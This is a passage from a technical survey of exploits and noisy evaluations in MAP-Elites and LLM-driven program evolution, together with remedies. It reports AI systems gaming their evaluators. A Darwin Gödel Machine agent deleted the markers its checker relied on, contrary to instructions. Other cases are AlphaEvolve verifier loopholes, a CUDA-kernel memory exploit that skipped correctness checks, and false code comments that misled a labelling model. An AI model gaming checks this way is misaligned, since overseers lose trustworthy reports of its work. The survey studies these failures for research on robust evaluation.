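A guarantee for the worst case needs a measure of distance between attacks. Suppose that the exploit gain changes by at most L for each unit of distance, and that every possible attack lies within a distance r of one that testers have checked. If no checked attack gains more than ε, then no attack of any kind gains more than

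ε + L × r

Testing more attacks improves this bound only if it reduces r, the largest gap between the tested attacks and the rest. Shihab and Afrin applied the formula to the Qwen archive with L = 0.46 and ε = 0.02. When they counted either five or 20 cells as checked, at least one cell was still one unit away, so the bound stayed at 0.48. It fell to 0.02 only when they counted all 25.

They do not treat 0.02 as a real guarantee. They measured distance between cells, but two attacks in the same cell can use quite different words. Their value for L was also only the largest they had observed. The bound does not cover anything outside the grid, such as the single empty sentence that received the maximum score.

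### Training on the exploits

A varied collection of exploits might still be useful as training data for repairing the scoring model. Shihab and Afrin split their problems into two halves, collected 20 exploits from one half, and trained the Qwen model to score each of them below the correct solution. The training also penalized changes to the scores of ordinary correct solutions. They then searched for new exploits of the repaired model on the other half.

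Before the repair, the search found exploits on eight of 54 problems. Afterwards, in three repetitions of the training, it found them on two, three and four problems. The largest gain fell from 0.333 to between 0.177 and 0.212. The repair therefore made exploits rarer but left some serious ones. The repaired model also ranked correct solutions above wrong ones more reliably, although its scores became less accurate as probabilities.

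Training on exploits found by random edits, by trying every combination or by keeping only the strongest attacks worked at least as well as training on the archive's exploits. Two of the 54 problems remained exploitable in each case, even though these collections contained only 13 exploits. Training on correct solutions alone changed nothing, so the benefit came from training on exploits, whichever search had found them. All 20 of the archive's exploits used verification padding, so the archive added no variety of mechanisms.

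Zhao and colleagues got the opposite result with their robot models. They trained each model further on its own successful runs in the difficult scenes that each search had found. The table shows the success rate averaged over the standard tasks and three held-out sets of difficult scenes, one from each search.

| Robot model | Original | Random scenes | CMA-ES scenes | Diversity search scenes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
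| π₀-FAST | 52.2% | 49.4% | 45.5% | 56.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 61.4% | 70.1% | 64.8% | 79.2% |
| π₀.₅ | 67.2% | 68.7% | 79.1% | 80.9% |

For OpenVLA-OFT, CMA-ES had found about as many difficult scenes as the diversity search, so the number of examples is unlikely to explain the gap of 14 percentage points. Zhao and colleagues attribute the gap to variety, since a model trained on many similar scenes adapts to that narrow set. The robots could fail because of a shifted bowl, a moved camera or different lighting, and practice with one does not necessarily help with the others. By contrast, nearly all of the Qwen grader's exploits depended on padding, and a handful of random examples was enough to teach it about padding.

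## Exploits in archives of programs written by language models

Shihab and Afrin's attacks came from a short list of permitted edits, which limited the exploits they could find. A language model that rewrites whole programs is not restricted to such a list. It may improve the algorithm, but it may also delete a necessary step or disable the code that checks the result.

In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) applied AlphaEvolve, a well-known system of this kind from Google DeepMind, to 67 mathematical problems. A language model rewrites some of the better programs found so far. An evaluator, usually written by the user, runs and scores each new program, and a database keeps the high scorers for later rewriting. In most of the 67 problems, the evolved program was itself a search method with a time limit, such as 100 seconds, and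 its score was that of the best mathematical object it found in that time.

### Which databases have cells

Only some of these databases have cells like a MAP-Elites archive. *MadEvolve* (Li, Zang and Münchmeyer, 2026) describes AlphaEvolve's database as a grid with three axes: a program's score, its length and how much its text differs from other programs. AlphaEvolve combines the grid with islands, which are separate populations that occasionally exchange their best programs. OpenEvolve, a similar open-source system, lets users choose the axes. The MadEvolve system, which Li and colleagues built to improve algorithms for cosmology, uses a version of AlphaEvolve's three axes. ShinkaEvolve has islands but no grid, and it rejects programs that are too similar to existing ones.

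A program's length and wording reveal little about what it does. An exploit made by deleting a few characters from a legitimate program looks almost the same as the original, so an archive that sorts programs by length and wording will usually assign both to one cell and keep only the exploit, which scores higher. Using the score as an axis should help, because an exploit with a much higher score lands in a different score band and the legitimate program keeps its cell.

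### Weak verifiers in mathematics

Georgiev and colleagues report a "cheating phenomenon", in which AlphaEvolve found loopholes in a problem's set-up instead of genuine solutions. Some loopholes arose because the verifier checked a condition only at separate points, although it had to hold everywhere. Others came from unreliable answers by cheap language models.

In this invented example, a function must never be negative between 0 and 1, and the verifier checks it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The function cos(20πx) equals 1 at all eleven points, but it equals −1 halfway between each pair. Checking more points would catch this function, but a faster wave could still pass. A limit on the slope closes the gap, by the same reasoning as Shihab and Afrin's bound for untested attacks. If the slope never exceeds L and the checked points are h apart, then

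f(x) ≥ lowest checked value − L × h/2

The verifier should accept a function only if the right-hand side is at least zero. For the cosine, L is about 62.8 and h is 0.1, which gives 1 − 3.14 = −2.14, so the verifier rejects it. This test also rejects some valid functions until the points are close enough together.

### A coding agent that deleted the markers

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) let coding agents rewrite their own code. Each agent is a language model plus the code that gives it tools and instructions, and only the code changes. The archive keeps every agent that runs and can still edit code, without sorting them into cells. Any agent in the archive can become a parent, but those with high scores and few offspring are the most likely to be chosen.

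One experiment aimed to stop the language model from inventing tool calls. In long sessions, it sometimes wrote out a fake call and its results, such as a report that all tests had passed, without running anything. To detect this, the agent's code added special markers to the record whenever it really used a tool. If those markers appeared in the model's own text, the model had imitated a tool call. The highest possible score was 2.

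Agent 114 scored 2.0 after only two modifications. It had deleted the code that wrote the markers, despite an instruction not to change them, so the detector found nothing. Agent 96 had scored 1.67 without an exploit. The archive kept both agents because it never deletes a working one.

Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking functions from the agents, because exploits were more common when agents could see those functions. Hiding them did not prevent this exploit, because the check relied on markers written by code that the agents could edit.

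In February 2025, Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, announced that its AI CUDA Engineer had made programs for graphics processors 10 to 100 times faster. The system evolved the programs and rewarded speed, provided the output was correct. Outside programmers tested some of the published programs and found that the gains were not real. Sakana then acknowledged that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code, which let some programs avoid the correctness check, and strengthened the evaluation.

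### Five missing characters

In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) document an exploit in a database that does have cells. They used OpenEvolve, which sorted the programs on each island into cells by length and by difference from other programs. When a language model reads a long prompt, it stores data about every token (a word or part of a word) in a cache, which can take up a lot of memory. The evolved programs had to choose which tokens to keep. Fitness was the model's score on RULER, a test of long prompts, with the rest of the cache deleted.

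Two of four runs reported a score of 95.6, the same as with no compression. This was suspicious because discarding data should reduce accuracy somewhat. The researchers recorded which tokens the programs kept and found that they kept all of them. Each program arranged the tokens so that the k most important came last, but omitted the slice `[-k:]` that would have cut the list down to those k. The evaluator did not check the length of the list.

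Poudel and colleagues put the missing characters back and made the evaluator reject any program that returned the wrong number of tokens. With 88% of the cache discarded, one repaired program scored 68.2 and the other 27.0, while the best method from their project scored 84.6. The two programs had looked equally good with the exploit in place because a program's ranking of tokens has no effect on its score when it keeps them all. The search therefore could not distinguish a fairly good ranking from a useless one.

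The same omission appeared in a longer run of 1,500 iterations. At iteration 1,073 the best program used no exploit, scored 90.7 and relied on the same three signals as the project's best method. By iteration 1,264 an exploit from another island led with a score of 95.6, and the search had not kept the earlier program. Poudel and colleagues reported that earlier program as the result of the run. Comments in the starting program marked the selection code as off limits, but OpenEvolve did not enforce them, and its standard prompt did not mention them. Poudel and colleagues propose that the system reject any edit outside the permitted region.

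### A misleading average

MadEvolve's exploit came from how fitness was averaged, not from a missing check. Li and colleagues wanted to reconstruct the early distribution of matter in the universe from its later, more clumped state. They first measured fitness as the correlation between the reconstruction and the truth, averaged equally over all length scales. The search found programs that gave up a lot of accuracy at large scales for slight gains at small ones. In an average over ten scales, for instance, gaining 0.03 on each of eight small scales outweighs losing 0.1 on each of two large ones.

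The programs were useless because the signal cosmologists wanted to recover is at large scales. Li and colleagues added a penalty for poor correlation at those scales, which stopped the exploit. A stricter check of the programs' output would not have helped, since the evaluator had calculated the average correctly.

### False comments that filled an archive

Programs can also exploit the archive's axes. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from ACES, a system that generates programming puzzles. Its archive, modelled on MAP-Elites, has a cell for each combination of ten programming skills. One language model writes a puzzle with its solution, and the system verifies that the code is correct. A second model then reads the code and labels the skills it requires, and these labels determine the puzzle's cell.

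In a test that started from only three puzzles, the first model began adding false comments that listed skills a puzzle needed, such as tree traversal, although the code was simple and unrelated to those skills. The second model repeated these skills in its labels, and puzzles with false labels filled most of the archive. The check for correct code couldn't prevent this because the code was correct. The researchers fixed the problem by showing the second model only the solution code, without the comments.

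The same collection includes Rainbow Teaming, which used MAP-Elites to find prompts that make a language model respond unsafely. Its archive instead filled with prompts that led the scoring model to label safe responses as unsafe. Rainbow Teaming then replaced the score with a judge that compares responses.

### How an exploit spreads through prompts

In ordinary MAP-Elites, an exploit reaches new cells through its own mutated copies. When a language model writes the new programs, an exploit can also spread through the prompt, which usually includes other stored programs as examples besides the parent. Poudel and colleagues included three to five examples, chosen for high scores or for variety. MadEvolve's prompts include the best program found so far, so an exploit with the top score can appear beside every parent. The model can then add the trick to a legitimate program from a distant cell,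 whereas a random mutation of that program would have to find the trick by chance.

The invented robot archive with 25 cells shows how much this could matter. Bug B started in one cell, and one copy in ten kept it. Suppose that every prompt now shows the exploit and that one new program in ten adopts it, whatever its parent. When k cells hold exploits, the chance that the next program converts another cell is

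0.1 × (25 − k)/25

This chance no longer depends on how many parents are exploits. The table shows the average number of evaluations before exploits occupy a given number of cells.

| Route | 2 cells | 13 cells | All 25 cells |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copies of the exploit only | 260 | 940 | 1,900 |
| Exploit shown in every prompt | 10 | 170 | 940 |

The difference is greatest at the start, when a user has the best chance of stopping the spread. However, the one-in-ten adoption rate is a guess, and the studies described here do not measure it.

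*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) provides the closest measurement. Its system, Vesper, has islands but no cells. Vesper's agents had to pack 26 circles into a unit square and make the sum of the radii as large as possible. A second agent inspected each program and kept exploits out of the database. With GPT-5.2-codex, this inspector rejected 16.6% of programs when the agent writing them could look up earlier attempts, and 7.8% when it could not.

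Copying may not explain that difference, because the database stored only programs that had passed the inspection and so should have contained few exploits to copy. Each figure is also an average of only two runs. A better test would give the model the same exploit-free parent programs with and without an exploit among the examples, then count how often that exploit appears in the new programs. Finding one exploit in many cells does not prove copying, since the missing `[-k:]` turned up in several runs.

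Ishibashi and colleagues warn that a single stored exploit can dominate the choice of parents and make the rest of the search meaningless. Their results only weakly support this. In runs without inspection by the second agent, the highest recorded score exceeded ten billion. But after they removed all scores above 3, the best packing from those runs scored 2.63599, as good as any from the runs with inspection. The exploits ruined the ranking, but the search still found good packings.

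### Exact checks and formal proofs

A little geometry would have exposed the score of ten billion. The circles cannot cover more area than the square, so π(r₁² + … + r₂₆²) ≤ 1. For any 26 numbers, the square of their sum is at most 26 times the sum of their squares. Together these give

r₁ + … + r₂₆ ≤ √(26/π) ≈ 2.88

Any higher score is impossible. A false score of 2.7 would pass this test, so a full verifier should confirm that every circle lies inside the square and that none of the 325 pairs of circles overlap. The verifier must also run where the agent cannot edit it, or the agent could disable it as agent 114 did.

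Mathematical proof goes further, because it can cover cases that no evaluator has tested. Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to look for small Kakeya sets, sets of points that contain a line in every direction. The points had coordinates in finite number systems, one for each prime number. The evaluator tested each construction on many large primes, but one that passed could still have failed on others. For one construction in three dimensions, a second AI system, Deep Think, derived a proof and a formula for the set's size. A third, AlphaProof, translated the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

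The proofs in four and five dimensions were harder. AlphaProof could not handle the four-dimensional one in 2025, and the mathematicians checked both by hand. All of these proofs came after AlphaEvolve had found the constructions, so they could catch a false result but could not keep exploits out of the database during the search. A proof also guarantees only the statement it proves. MadEvolve's programs did have a high average correlation, but proving it would not have made them more useful.

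### Tests that the archive never sees

Held-out evaluation tests the finished programs on something that had no influence on the search. Studies of Core War show why this is useful. In this game, small programs called warriors share a simulated computer's memory and try to make one another crash. In *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote the warriors and standard MAP-Elites stored them. The archive's behavioural axes were the number of processes a warrior starts and how much of the memory it covers.

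They first ran a separate search against each of 294 human-written warriors. Together, the evolved warriors beat or tied 96.3% of these opponents, but each one beat or tied only 27.9% on average. Most had high fitness because they suited one particular opponent, which is an exploit if the aim is a warrior that also does well against opponents it did not evolve against.

Kumar and colleagues therefore measured general strength separately, in battles against 317 human-written warriors whose results did not affect the archive. When the programs in each new search had to fight the champions of earlier rounds, this score rose from round to round.

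The archive's own numbers are a poor substitute. Donaghy and Rastogi (2026), in *DEI*, ran four Core War searches side by side that sent their champions to one another as opponents and, where a cell was empty, as new elites. When all four used the same model, their merged archive had a QD-score of 29.85, compared with 20.46 for a single search with the same total number of model calls. On held-out opponents, the result depended on the model:

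| Model | Held-out opponents beaten or tied, single search | Four searches with the same model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.5% | 82.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.0% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 75.0% | 72.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 65.0% | 53.8% |

Some of these figures varied a lot between runs, so the small differences mean little. The two QD-scores are also hard to compare, because fitness depends on the opponents each search collected.

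Held-out questions do not expose an exploit when the fault is in the code that runs the test. Poudel and colleagues scored programs in two stages, the second on held-out questions, and the exploit from iteration 1,264 scored about 96 in both because neither stage detected the extra tokens. The second-stage score also made up three quarters of the fitness, so the search was optimizing for it too.

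A test with different tasks and different code is more convincing. Zhang and colleagues tested the best agent evolved on SWE-bench, a set of repairs to Python software, on Polyglot, which has tasks in several programming languages. It solved 28.9% of them, compared with 14.2% for the original agent, and an exploit specific to SWE-bench could not have produced that gain.

### Tracing an exploit to its origin

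Most of these systems can record which program each new one came from. For every ancestor of its best program, MadEvolve stores the score, the language model that proposed it and the exact change to the code. Its reports show the score at each step, so a researcher can start with the change that produced a sudden jump. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps similar records, and the change that produced agent 114 plainly deletes the markers.

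An ancestry record tracks only parents, though. If a model copies an exploit from another example in its prompt, the new program's ancestry leads back to programs without the exploit. To trace the copy, the system would also have to save the examples it showed the model for each new program.

MadEvolve also has a language model explain how the winning program differs from the original. Li and colleagues found these explanations useful for spotting changes that might be artefacts of the score, but they note that the limited reasoning of current models weakens the reports. A model may also repeat false comments in the code, such as those found in ACES. A researcher who suspects an exploit should therefore read the code changes, not just the explanation.

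## Lucky evaluations and overrated elites

The exploits described so far get undeserved scores every time the evaluator runs, but a solution can also get one once, by luck. A simulated robot may start each trial in a slightly different posture, or a sensor may misread its speed. MAP-Elites normally evaluates each solution only once. A poor gait that has one good trial can therefore enter the archive with a score it will never reach again, and there it looks just like an exploit.

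### How luck builds up in a cell

Suppose 100 candidates with the same true fitness compete for one cell, and each evaluation adds a normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The cell keeps the candidate with the highest score. The largest of 100 such errors is about 2.5 on average, so the winner's score overstates its true fitness by that amount.

Averaging N evaluations of each candidate divides the standard deviation of the error by √N. With 32 evaluations per candidate, the winner's score is too high by only 2.5/√32, or about 0.44, but this takes 3,200 evaluations instead of 100. The overrating also grows with the number of candidates, so a longer search makes it worse.

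| Candidates for the cell | Overrating with one evaluation each | With 32 evaluations each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.27 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 0.44 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 0.57 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 0.68 |

A lucky elite is hard to remove. If it is overrated by 2.5, a candidate of equal merit needs an error above 2.5 to replace it, which has a 0.6% chance of happening. A candidate that is truly better by 1 still needs an error above 1.5, which has a 7% chance. The search would have to find about 15 such candidates before one got in, and that one would be overrated too. *Extract-QD Framework* (Flageat, Huber and colleagues, 2025) describes the result as an escalation, in which the scores in the archive become more and more unrealistic.

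Erratic solutions benefit most from lucky evaluations. Flageat, Janmohamed and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Performance-Reproducibility Trade-off in Quality-Diversity*, give the example of a controller that makes a robot walk in only 1% of trials. It will probably fail if it is evaluated once. But mutation keeps producing similar controllers, and if 100 of them each get one trial, the chance that at least one walks is 63%.

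### Solutions in the wrong cells

Noise also affects the descriptor, so a solution can land in the wrong cell. Flageat, Huber and colleagues describe a four-legged robot whose sensor wrongly registers that it is walking on three legs. Even if the gait's speed is measured accurately, it is faster than any real three-legged gait, so it takes the three-legged cell and the archive loses the real ones.

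The damage depends on how large the noise is compared with the cells. Suppose a grid has two axes and a solution's true descriptor is at the centre of a cell. If the noise on each axis has a standard deviation equal to the width of a cell, one evaluation puts the solution in the right cell only 15% of the time, while the average of 32 evaluations does so 99% of the time. If the noise is ten times larger, even the average of 100 evaluations is right only 15% of the time, and reaching 90% takes about 1,500 evaluations. *Benchmark tasks for Quality-Diversity applied to Uncertain domains* (Flageat, Grillotti and Cully, 2023) included noise of this size in a set of eight test tasks for a simulated arm. Both plain MAP-Elites and a version that averaged 30 evaluations failed under it.

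Solutions that behave erratically can also occupy several cells, because their near-copies land in many different cells of the grid. Flageat and Cully (2023), in *Uncertain Quality-Diversity*, credit Engebraaten and colleagues with pointing out this bias. A steady solution's copies mostly compete with one another for a single cell, while an erratic solution's copies compete in many cells and are more likely to survive. An archive filled this way looks diverse but may contain only a few kinds of solution.

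### Illusory and corrected archives

Researchers call the archive that a noisy search returns the illusory archive. To find out what it is worth, they build a corrected archive:

1. Evaluate every elite again many times.
2. Take the average or median of its new scores and descriptors.
3. Put the elite into an empty grid according to these values.
4. Where several elites land in one cell, keep the best.

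The corrected archive usually has gaps, because some elites leave their cells and nothing replaces them. Earlier studies re-evaluated each elite 50 times. Flageat and Cully compared different numbers of re-evaluations with a reference of 16,384 and found that the error stopped shrinking noticeably beyond 512. Re-evaluating every elite 512 times in a full archive of 1,024 cells takes more than half a million evaluations. The results are used only to measure how well the search did, not to guide it.

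In *Fast and stable MAP-Elites in noisy domains using deep grids*, Flageat and Cully (2020) added noise to the fitness and descriptors in three tasks: a mathematical test function, a simulated arm and a simulated six-legged robot. Fewer than 20% of the elites in plain MAP-Elites archives were in the right cell.

In 2023, Flageat and Cully compared plain MAP-Elites with a program that only generated random controllers and stored the best in each cell. One of their tasks was the Walker, a simulated two-legged robot that started each trial with slightly different joint positions and speeds. On this task, the random program had the higher QD-score after correction. Flageat and Cully explain that MAP-Elites keeps evaluating variations on its existing elites until some receive lucky evaluations, whereas random controllers do not get these repeated chances. They report this reversal only for the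 Walker. On all four of their tasks, methods designed for noise did better than both programs.

### A hopping robot that fell over

*Approximating Gradients for Differentiable Quality Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (Tjanaka, Fontaine and colleagues, 2022) describes an overrated elite in the Hopper task, in which a one-legged robot earns most of its score for moving forward quickly. A score of 2,500 counts as having learned to do this. The best elite in a MAP-Elites archive had a recorded score of 2,648, but when the researchers watched it, it hopped forward a few steps and fell down. They had evaluated each of the million solutions in a run only once because more evaluations were not feasible.

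They then ran every elite ten more times and compared the average with the recorded score. The table shows how much MAP-Elites archives lost in four tasks. The last column divides the loss by the gap between the average recorded score and the lowest score that any method stored in that task.

| Simulated robot | Average loss per elite | Share of the average recorded score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ant (four legs) | 109 | 10% |
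| Half-Cheetah (two legs) | 339 | 8% |
| Hopper (one leg) | 509 | 28% |
| Walker (two legs) | 186 | 43% |

Overrating can also distort comparisons between algorithms. On the Hopper, MAP-Elites had a QD-score about 819,000 points higher than one of the new methods Tjanaka and colleagues tested. That method's elites lost only 187 points each when re-tested. Subtracting each archive's losses shrinks the lead to about 494,000, even if every elite stays in its cell.

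### Evaluating every solution many times

The simplest remedy is fixed sampling. The program evaluates every new solution N times and uses the average score and descriptor to decide whether it enters the archive. For example, each Hearthstone deck's score is an average over 200 games.

Fixed sampling takes a lot of computation. If a computer can run 1,024 evaluations at once, plain MAP-Elites tests 1,024 new solutions in each generation (one round of the loop), while fixed sampling with 32 evaluations per solution (N = 32) tests only 32. Flageat, Chalumeau and Cully (2022), in *Empirical analysis of PGA-MAP-Elites for Neuroevolution in Uncertain Domains*, used only ten evaluations per solution on the walking tasks. They say that with 30, the search would not have filled the grid.

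The extra evaluations are worthwhile on simple tasks, where they produce much better archives. In the 2020 experiments, averaging 50 evaluations clearly improved on plain MAP-Elites. In the 2023 comparison, which gave both methods the same number of evaluations per generation, fixed sampling did worse than plain MAP-Elites with the smallest budget, and no better on the six-legged robot and the Ant.

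Flageat and Cully suspect that fixed sampling hinders exploration. Early controllers cannot yet walk reliably, but some of them lead to controllers that can. Suppose the archive sorts controllers by how far the robot gets, and one controller walks four metres in a quarter of its trials and falls at the start in the rest. A single evaluation has a one-in-four chance of putting it in the empty four-metre cell, where it can become a parent. The average of many evaluations puts it in the one-metre cell, where a steadier controller will probably outscore it. In their 2024 study of the Ant, Flageat, Janmohamed and colleagues found that fixed sampling got stuck with small archives, so the search had few parents.

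Averaging a few evaluations can be worse than using one. In one of the arm tasks, the noise usually changed the score only a little but occasionally lowered it by about one point. Plain MAP-Elites did better on this task than the version that averaged 30 evaluations, probably because a single evaluation usually misses the rare penalty, while an average of 30 often includes one or two. Each penalty lowers the average by about 0.03, which may be more than the real difference between two good solutions.

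### Spending evaluations on promising solutions

Most new solutions are poor, so evaluating all of them 32 times is wasteful. Adaptive sampling, which Justesen, Risi and Mouret proposed in 2019, evaluates a solution more times if it might enter the archive. A new solution can replace an elite only if it is still ahead after as many evaluations as the elite has had, and the program drops it earlier if it looks unpromising. Each time an elite beats a new solution, the program evaluates the elite once more, so its average score gradually becomes reliable even if its early scores were lucky.

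The first version left every elite in the cell where it first landed. When Flageat and Cully reproduced it in 2020, it did worse than plain MAP-Elites. Some elites had truly high fitness but were in the wrong cells because of descriptor errors. Better fitness estimates made these errors permanent by preventing lucky newcomers from replacing those elites, as they might otherwise have done.

A second version moves an elite to another cell when its average descriptor falls there. It also keeps several solutions per cell, so the next best can replace an elite that leaves. This version matched the results of averaging 50 evaluations and reached them sooner.

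But the method is slow on modern hardware because its evaluations cannot all run at the same time. The number of evaluations a newcomer needs depends on which elite it is compared with, and can change as results come in. In the 2025 comparison, adaptive sampling did well on the arm but poorly on robots with more parameters to set, where it used much of its budget on re-testing.

### Deep-Grid

Deep-Grid, which Flageat and Cully introduced in their 2020 paper, avoids repeated evaluations altogether. Each cell holds up to 50 solutions.

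1. Pick a filled cell at random.
2. Pick a parent from the cell, with a chance proportional to its fitness.
3. Mutate the parent and evaluate the copy once.
4. Add the copy to the cell it lands in. If that cell is full, delete one of its occupants at random, whatever their scores.

A lucky score therefore doesn't protect a solution from being replaced. In a full cell, each newcomer has a 1-in-50 chance of displacing any given occupant, so a solution survives 50 arrivals on average. A kind of solution lasts only if it keeps producing copies that land in the same cell. Copies of a solution that belongs in the cell tend to land there, while copies of a misplaced or erratic one mostly land elsewhere. The cell slowly fills with near-copies of a repeatable solution, and their scores together act as repeated evaluations of it.

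In the three noisy tasks, about 80% of Deep-Grid's cells were correct, compared with fewer than 20% for plain MAP-Elites. Deep-Grid also needed fewer evaluations than the sampling methods. However, it is as likely to delete the best solution in a cell as the worst, so it has trouble converging on the very best solutions.

Deep-Grid also assumes that solutions in the same cell are similar enough to stand in for one another. This assumption seems to fail for large neural networks, where very different controllers can produce the same pattern of foot contact. On four walking tasks with about 20,000 parameters each, Deep-Grid's QD-score fell almost as much on re-testing as plain MAP-Elites' did, and the score of its best solution often fell more.

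### Re-testing the archive

Archive-sampling, one of the methods Flageat and Cully proposed in 2023, admits new solutions easily and re-tests them later. In each generation, the program empties the archive, re-evaluates every stored solution, updates its average score and descriptor, and puts it back where it now belongs. It then adds new solutions in the usual way. A brittle early controller can therefore serve as a parent for a while before repeated tests remove it.

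An elite that starts out overrated by 2.5 is overrated by 1.25 on average after one re-test, 0.83 after two and 0.25 after nine, because the new errors tend to cancel out. A newcomer with a single lucky score can still displace a well-tested elite, but it is re-tested in the next generation. Each cell also keeps a second solution in reserve. A variant of the method evaluates newcomers as many times as the typical stored solution, which gave slightly better archives but took longer.

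Both versions were by far the best on the Ant, the hardest of the four tasks, while Deep-Grid was ahead on the other three. The number of evaluations they need depends on the size of the archive. With 1,024 cells and two solutions per cell, they need 2,048 evaluations per generation before testing any new solutions.

Extract-MAP-Elites, a 2025 method by Flageat, Huber and colleagues, removes this dependence by spending a fixed 25% of each generation's evaluations on re-testing stored solutions and the rest on new ones. Each cell keeps up to eight candidates, ranked by average fitness. The program picks candidates for re-testing at random but strongly favours those near the top. It takes them out of the archive, and the candidates below them move up. After the re-test, it adds them and the new solutions to the archive under the same rules. Only the top candidate in each cell appears in the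 final archive.

The table shows how the methods used 1,024 evaluations per generation in the 2025 comparison.

| Method | Solutions stored per cell | Use of 1,024 evaluations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain MAP-Elites | 1 | 1,024 new solutions, once each |
| Fixed sampling | 1 | 32 new solutions, 32 times each |
| Adaptive sampling | 8 | Varies with the number of close contests |
| Deep-Grid | 32 | 1,024 new solutions, once each |
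| Archive-sampling, 256 cells | 2 | 512 for re-tests, 512 for new solutions |
| Extract-MAP-Elites | 8 | 256 for re-tests, 768 for new solutions |

Extract-MAP-Elites matched the best method on every task and beat all the others on the Ant. Archive-sampling could not run on the Ant or the six-legged robot because re-testing those archives would have exceeded the budget. Each result comes from ten runs on simulated tasks commonly used in this field, so Extract-MAP-Elites is a sensible first choice for a new noisy task, but it has not been proven to be the best.

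Re-testing also combines well with other improvements. PGA-MAP-Elites makes half of its new controllers by ordinary mutation and half with a neural network that has learned which changes are likely to raise the score. The network's training includes random disturbances, which probably explains why its controllers repeat their scores better than those of plain MAP-Elites. Without any re-testing, the best PGA-MAP-Elites controllers lost less than 20% of their recorded score on all four walking tasks, and less than 5% on two of them. When Flageat, Huber and colleagues kept the total number of evaluations the same but used a quarter of them for re-tests, the method's corrected QD-score rose on all three tasks they tried.

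### Fast gaits and repeatable gaits

Even with perfect averages, the user still has to choose between performance and reproducibility, here meaning how consistently a solution repeats its descriptor. For example, one gait might reach the highest possible speed but often end up in the wrong place, while another is 20% slower but goes to the same place every time. Reproducibility matters because users often pick a solution by its descriptor, such as when they want to send a robot to a particular spot.

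Averaging does not favour reproducible solutions by itself. In one of the arm tasks, every solution had the same fitness, but some landed close to their average position and others scattered widely. Neither plain MAP-Elites nor fixed sampling reliably chose the steadier ones, but a version that ranked solutions by reproducibility did.

Flageat, Janmohamed and colleagues argue that no algorithm can settle this trade-off, since it depends on what the user wants. They ask the user how much fitness, δf, a gain of δr in reproducibility is worth. One of their methods then ranks solutions by

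fitness + (δf/δr) × reproducibility

For example, the fast gait might score 100 for speed and 80 for reproducibility, and the steady gait 80 and 100. If 10 points of reproducibility are worth 5 points of speed, the weight on reproducibility is 0.5, and the fast gait wins by 140 to 130. If those 10 points are worth 15 points of speed, the weight is 1.5, and the steady gait wins by 230 to 220.

A second method compares a newcomer directly with the elite. The newcomer replaces the elite if its fitness is higher by at least δf, if it is at least as good in both fitness and reproducibility, or if it gains at least δr in reproducibility and loses no more than δf in fitness. A third method, for users who cannot state a preference beforehand, stores several solutions in each cell, from fast and erratic to slow and steady.

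These methods were meant to respect preferences, but on the Walker they also produced archives with higher corrected QD-scores than earlier methods did. The improvement on the six-legged robot was less certain. On the Ant, the versions that used fixed sampling still got stuck. An older method that accepts a new solution only if both fitness and reproducibility improve failed on a test task where the search first had to pass through less reproducible solutions. Demanding reliability too strictly can therefore keep the search from reaching solutions that are both good and reliable.

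### Exploits that pass every re-test

Re-evaluating a solution removes luck from its score, but a repeatable exploit passes every re-test. Bug B, from the invented 25-cell archive, would add 10 to the recorded speed in all 512 re-evaluations. The images that fooled AlexNet would also pass, since a classifier normally gives the same picture the same confidence each time.

Removing luck can help an exploit. Suppose 100 honest gaits with a true speed of 0.5 have competed for a cell, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. The luckiest has a recorded speed of about 0.75. An exploit that reliably scores 0.6 cannot replace it until re-testing brings its recorded speed back to 0.5. A method that rewards reproducibility favors the exploit further if the honest gait is at all erratic.

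An exploit that works only occasionally may also survive, depending on how the program combines the scores. Suppose a gait with a true speed of 0.3 triggers bug B in one trial out of 20, raising its average recorded speed to 0.8. By average, it beats a gait that reaches 0.5 without the bug. Its median stays close to 0.3, because the other 19 trials are normal. Flageat and Cully found little difference between averages and medians in archives from their own noisy tasks, but the choice can decide whether a rare exploit with a very high score is kept. The median no longer filters out the exploit once it works in more than half of the trials.

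Flageat, Janmohamed and colleagues distinguish reproducibility from robustness. A reproducible solution performs consistently under the random variation that the search already included. A robust one also performs well when something else changes, such as the friction of the floor. A gait that depends on one exact friction value in the simulator can be reproducible and still fail on a slightly different floor. Exposing this weakness requires a test that changes the simulator, such as the randomized simulations engineers use before trying a controller on a real robot.

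## Constraints and separate archives for infeasible solutions

Re-testing cannot remove an exploit that works every time, but designers who recognize the exploit can write a rule against it. A constraint is a test that a solution must pass before it can become an elite, whatever its score. A solution is feasible if it passes every constraint and infeasible if it fails any. Two repairs described earlier were constraints: the larger minimum size for Cheney's soft robots and the token count that Poudel and colleagues added to their evaluator.

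A constraint that catches an exploit removes its score X(c) from the comparison with the best honest score H(c), so the best honest solution keeps the cell even if it scores far lower. If designers add the constraint during a run, the program has to recheck the existing elites and remove those that fail, and the search has to refill their cells.

### Rejection and restricted axes

The simplest way to apply a constraint is to discard every infeasible solution as soon as the evaluator has tested it. Designers can get the same effect by leaving a region out of the descriptor space. The invented archive with a force axis had 25 cells for normal contact force and 25 for abnormal force. If the designers delete the abnormal half, gaits that trigger bug B have no cell. The program must then discard those gaits rather than move them to the nearest remaining cell, where they would outscore and replace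 gaits that don't use the bug.

*Environment Design for Reliable Shared Autonomy with Probabilistic Guarantees* (2026) combines explicit rules with restricted axes in an archive of object layouts for robot workspaces. The archive sorts layouts by the average distance between objects and by how far the objects' centre lies from the middle of the workspace. Each axis covers only the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile of 10,000 random layouts. The rules require every object to lie within an area of 55 by 90 centimetres and at least 12 centimetres from any other.

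### Penalties that are too small

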